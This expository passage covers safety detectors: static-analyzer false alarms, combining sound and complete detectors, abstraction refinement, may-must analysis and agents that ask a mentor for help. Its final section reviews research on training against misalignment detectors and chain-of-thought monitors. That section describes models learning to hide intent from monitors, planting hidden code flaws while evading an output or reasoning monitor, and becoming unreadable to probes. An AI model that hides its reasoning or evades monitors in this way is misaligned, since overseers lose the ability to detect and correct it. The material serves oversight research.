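Most of the evidence on which errors to accept comes from programmers who use static analyzers. Johnson, Song and colleagues (2013) interviewed 20 developers, who all thought such tools were worth using, but false alarms and the way the tools presented warnings were among the reasons they were put off. In a survey by Christakis and Bird, described in *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), developers at Microsoft were willing to accept some missed bugs in exchange for far fewer false alarms.

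False alarms can greatly outnumber real bugs. *Actionable Warning Is Not Enough* (2025) collected analyzer warnings from 500 popular C projects and counted 39,052 false alarms and 1,889 warnings that developers had acted on, fewer than 5% of the total. Some of the false alarms may be real bugs that nobody fixed. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) used warnings from the Chinese technology company Tencent, where reviewers checked each one by hand. Its filtered set has 328 false alarms and 105 real bugs, a precision of 24%, which is close to detector A's.

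Developers often respond to false alarms by adding a comment that silences the warning. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes a case where this would have been right, because an analyzer recommended deleting code it reported as unused, and the deletion would have broken the program. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements for Java* (2026) lists false alarms as one reason developers silence warnings, along with unclear messages, badly configured tools and warnings about other people's code.

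A sound analyzer misses every hazard when it is switched off. If a third of teams switch off detector A, it misses a third of the hazards across all teams, while detector B misses only a fifth if every team keeps it on. This argument is weaker for a shield that blocks actions automatically, since nobody has to read its warnings, but it still applies if users can disable the shield when it gets in their way. Programmers' tolerance for misses is also a poor guide to what people should accept from a surgical robot, because most software bugs can be repaired after release.

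### Sorting cases into three groups

A designer who has both detectors can combine them. Everything the complete detector flags is hazardous, and everything the sound detector lets through is safe. Cases that only the sound detector flags are undecided.

| Verdict | Group | Plans | Hazardous | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B flags it | Hazardous | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| A lets it through | Safe | 600 | 0 | 600 |
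| A flags it, B does not | Undecided | 320 | 20 | 300 |

Using A alone blocks all 320 undecided plans, and using B alone allows them all. The odds of a hazard in this group are 1 to 15, so the two detectors do equally well when allowing a hazard is 15 times as bad as blocking a safe plan. With both detectors, the designer can focus on these 320 plans, where extra effort makes a difference, and ignore the other 680.

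The sort is reliable only if both guarantees hold. If B flags a plan that A lets through, at least one guarantee has failed, and the designer has found a fault without waiting for an accident. But a guarantee can also fail without causing a disagreement, for instance when A lets through a hazard that B doesn't flag.

### Refining the abstraction

Some cases are undecided only because the analysis left out a detail. *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) describes a method that finds the missing detail automatically. It starts with an abstract model that allows every run of the program and may allow others. A search of the model may find a counterexample, which is a run that breaks a rule. If the real program can't follow that run, the counterexample is "spurious", or a false alarm, and the method uses it to improve the model.

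The file program from the discussion of interval analysis can illustrate one round. It uses a marker to record whether it opened a file, and checks the marker before closing the file. Closing a file that isn't open is the hazard. Kroening, Groce and Clarke divide the method into four steps, which here go as follows:

1. **Abstract.** The first model records only whether the file is open. It doesn't include the marker, so at the later check the program might go either way.
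2. **Verify.** A model checker finds a counterexample in which the program leaves the file closed and then closes it anyway.
3. **Check the counterexample.** The tool follows the same path in the real program. Leaving the file closed sets the marker to 0, but the program closes the file only if the marker is 1. No run can do both, so the counterexample is spurious.
4. **Refine.** The contradiction involves the marker, so the tool adds "the marker is 1" to the facts that the model records.

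In the new model, the file is either open with marker 1 or closed with marker 0 before the check. The program closes the file only in the first case, so the model checker finds no counterexample and has proved the program safe. If the program had set the marker to 1 on both paths, the counterexample would have passed step 3, and the tool would have found a real bug.

Tracking 20 markers in full could require about a million records. Refinement adds a marker only when a false alarm depends on it, so a program with 20 markers may need only two or three. Every model over-approximates the program, so the flagged set always contains H, and each round removes some false alarms from it. Rice's theorem still applies, so on some programs the method will keep refining forever. A designer who stops it early still has a sound detector, as long as the system blocks whatever remains undecided.

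### Combining "may" and "must"

Refinement improves the sound detector and uses real runs only to check its alarms. Other methods develop both detectors together. *Compositional May-Must Program Analysis* (Godefroid, Nori and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes "may" information, which holds for all runs of a program and can prove that it has no bugs, from "must" information, which holds for some runs and can prove that a bug exists. May information gives a sound detector, and must information gives a complete one.

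Their algorithm, SMASH, stores both kinds of information as short summaries of each procedure, a named part of a program that other parts can use. Suppose a procedure divides one number by another. A may summary could state that it never fails if the divisor is at least 1, and a must summary that it does fail if the divisor is 0. These settle many cases without another look inside the procedure:

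- If one part of the program always supplies a divisor of at least 1, the may summary proves that this use is safe, and the search for bugs can skip it.
- If a test run reaches the procedure with a divisor of 0, the must summary proves that the bug is real, and the tool can stop trying to prove safety.
- If the analysis knows only that the divisor lies between 0 and 5, the case is undecided. The tool can look for an input that makes the divisor 0 or refine the interval.

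In tests on 69 device drivers for Windows Vista, SMASH did significantly better than using either kind of information alone.

### Checking what remains

When analysis can't settle whether an action is hazardous, the designer needs other evidence. An accurate simulator can show that an action is hazardous, but a run without a failure doesn't prove that the action is safe. If the threshold is a 0.1% chance of failure, the 3/n rule requires about 3,000 independent runs without a failure for each undecided action.

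Human review can settle a case directly, but it has to be accurate and take little work. Suppose again that the penalty is 999 points for allowing a hazard and 1 point for blocking a safe plan. Blocking all 320 undecided plans, 20 of which are hazardous, adds 300 points, so perfect review is worthwhile if it adds less than 0.94 points per plan. When the penalty for a hazard is this high, even good reviewers can do worse than blocking everything. They must miss fewer than 1.5% of the hazards to do better, even if the review itself adds no points.

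Automated review has the same weakness. CodeCureAgent classifies each analyzer warning as real or false, then repairs the code or suppresses the warning. Whenever it suppresses a real warning, the combined system misses a hazard that the analyzer caught. An unsound reviewer therefore makes the combined system unsound even if the analyzer is sound.

### Asking for help before acting

An agent can also decide when to ask a person for help. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, trained simulated robots to recognize irreversible states, such as an object pushed off the table, and to avoid them or call for help after entering one. People then don't have to watch the robot all the time, but the help comes too late if the irreversible state is a catastrophe.

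Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that asks before it acts. At each of T steps, the agent sees a situation x and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has a payoff μ, the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step if none has happened yet. The agent never observes these payoffs. Multiplying them gives the probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout the run, and the agent's regret is

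(product of the mentor's payoffs) − (product of the agent's payoffs).

If the mentor would get through safely with probability 99% and the agent with probability 95%, the regret is 0.04. Plaut and colleagues want both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as T grows.

The agent needs some way to apply old advice to new situations. They assume "local generalization", which means that advice from a similar situation is almost as good as advice for the present one. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, then

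|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

With L = 0.1, following advice from a situation 0.01 away adds at most 0.001 to the risk. This L plays a similar role to the one in safe expansion, but the algorithm here doesn't need its value.

This assumption is not enough on its own. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the mentor's policy can be anything that satisfies it, an agent that asks on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. Their proof divides the situations into many small sections and gives each one its own correct action, unrelated to the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, the agent asks 1,000 times, and L is 1. The agent never asks about at least 9,000 sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. Each wrong guess adds an average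 risk of 1 in 40,000. After about 450,000 wrong guesses, the agent has roughly a 1 in 77,000 chance of having avoided catastrophe.

The positive result therefore also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One version of the condition limits the class's Littlestone dimension, a measure of how hard it is to learn when an opponent chooses the situations. The other limits its VC dimension, which measures how many arbitrary patterns it can fit, and requires that the situations aren't too concentrated in a few places. The algorithm has two parts:

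- It gives each candidate policy a weight. At random steps it asks the mentor and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answer, which limits the number of mistakes.
- On other steps it picks a policy at random according to the weights. It takes the action that this policy recommends only if the mentor has chosen the same action in a similar situation. Otherwise it asks, which limits the cost of each mistake.

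If n numbers describe each situation, the regret is at most proportional to T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions is at most proportional to T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). These bounds omit logarithms and factors that depend on the class and the range of situations. The table shows these powers for a million steps.

| Numbers describing a situation | Regret factor | Share of steps with a question |
|---|---|---|
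| 1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.06 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% |

The omitted factors could make the actual bounds much worse, so only the trend matters. Even with ten numbers, the guarantee is nearly useless after a million steps, and a camera image has far more than ten. The assumption about similar situations can also fail at a sharp boundary, such as the edge of the loading dock, where moving one more centimeter makes the robot fall. And because regret compares the agent with the mentor, the guarantee means little if the mentor is careless. Plaut and colleagues suggest that people should perhaps avoid applications that have no safe mentor.

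The result shows that an agent can learn without entering hazards. In apple tasting, a learner can correct a false alarm only by trying the flagged state. Here the mentor supplies the missing information before the agent acts.

The agent in that model only has to survive. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) adds rewards and lets actions permanently change which states the agent can reach. In one example, an agent must choose between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it cannot tell them apart without help. Under similar assumptions, the paper proves that an agent's average reward can approach the mentor's while its questions become rare, although this bound also weakens quickly as n grows.

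### Train against the detector, or keep it for measurement?

A designer with several detectors must also decide which ones to use in training. The choice is easy for a sound detector, because an agent can't learn to evade a detector that misses nothing. People disagree about whether to train with unsound detectors, especially those for misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend.

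MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, argues for keeping them out of training. Suppose that 90% of a developer's training ideas produce misaligned models, and that a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Suppose also that a misaligned model needs only a slight change to pass. If the developer penalizes failing the test during training, misaligned models will probably learn to pass while remaining misaligned, so only about 10% of the resulting models will be aligned. If the developer instead tests each finished model, discards failures and tries another idea, the models that pass consist of

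- aligned models: 10% × 90% = 9% of all models trained
- misaligned models: 90% × 10% = 9% of all models trained

and half of them are aligned. The developer has to train between five and six models on average to get one that passes. The difference has the same cause as the failure of the cost threshold: a detector's error rates apply only to the kind of models on which someone measured them.

The benefit shrinks quickly when aligned models are rarer or the test is worse at telling them from misaligned ones. MacDermott concedes that if only 1% of models are aligned and they are just twice as likely as misaligned models to pass, about 2% of the passing models will be aligned. One commenter adds that training ideas may succeed or fail together, and then trying another one helps little. Developers who use the test results to choose their next idea are also optimizing against the test, though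 more slowly than training would.

*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* uses a simple model to show another risk, which is that training against a detector can increase the share of models with misalignment it misses. Suppose that without the detector, 60% of models would be aligned, 30% misaligned in a way the detector catches, and 10% misaligned in a way it misses. If training removes the 30% and leaves the ratio of the other two groups unchanged, 86% of models will be aligned, but the undetected share will rise from 10% to 14%. Discarding failures and retraining until a model passes has the same effect. The risk stays at 10% only if the developer is willing to stop after a failed test. This calculation leaves out the possibility that penalizing detectable misbehavior makes a model better behaved in general, which is the main hope of those who favor training.

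Neel Nanda, in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, defends research on that possibility. All alignment training already optimizes some imperfect measure of good behavior, such as a judge's ratings, and Nanda sees no reason in principle to exclude measures based on a model's internal activity. Such measures might reveal whether a model behaved well only because it detected that someone was watching. Nanda also argues that a detector only has to be harder to fool than the task is to do properly.

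A commenter, Bronson Schoen, replies that developers need at least one detector that training has not touched. If they train on a model's behavior, they can still check its written reasoning, and if they train on the reasoning, they can still check its internal activity. If they train on the internal activity too, good results may only mean that the model has learned to hide the evidence there. Nanda answers that there are many ways to read internal activity, so one method may work after another has failed, but is more worried about retraining a probe repeatedly during training, which pressures the model to become unreadable by any probe.

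The warning against training is strongest for written reasoning, or chain of thought. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025) quotes OpenAI's finding that penalizing bad thoughts can teach a model to hide its intent without ending the misbehavior. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) points out that the monitor in that experiment saw the model's reasoning but not its actions, so the model could go on cheating as long as it stopped writing about it. In another experiment, Anthropic researchers rewarded a model for planting hidden flaws in code without being caught. It learned to use its reasoning to get past a monitor of its output or a monitor of its reasoning, but not both at once.

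That essay favors training on some detectors and keeping others, with different blind spots, out of training. It also recommends doing more than subtracting points when a detector finds a failure, such as fixing the loophole that allowed it. Cundy and Gleave likewise recommend additional monitoring that is not used in training, even when a lie detector catches more than 90% of lies.

A detector can weaken even when it is kept out of training. Aether Research's *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* reports small, preliminary experiments in which training against a language model judge sometimes weakened a separate probe, and training against a probe sometimes weakened the judges. In some cases a held-out detector still ranked cheating above honest work but gave both lower scores, so a new threshold would have made it useful again. Checking held-out detectors during training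 would reveal such problems earlier, but developers who adjust training after every check are starting to train on those detectors.

Developers can also train against a reserved detector by accident. OpenAI has a policy against grading chains of thought, but its *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026) reports that the company did so in some of the training for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear sign that the models' reasoning had become less informative. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees, but notes that the tests could have missed a rare effect. If a model had mentioned wanting power in one of every thousand graded attempts and been penalized only in those attempts, it could have learned to stop mentioning it while its overall score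 for readable reasoning stayed the same. Redwood Research adds that a similar mistake at Anthropic exposed the reasoning of three of its models to grading in 8% of training episodes.
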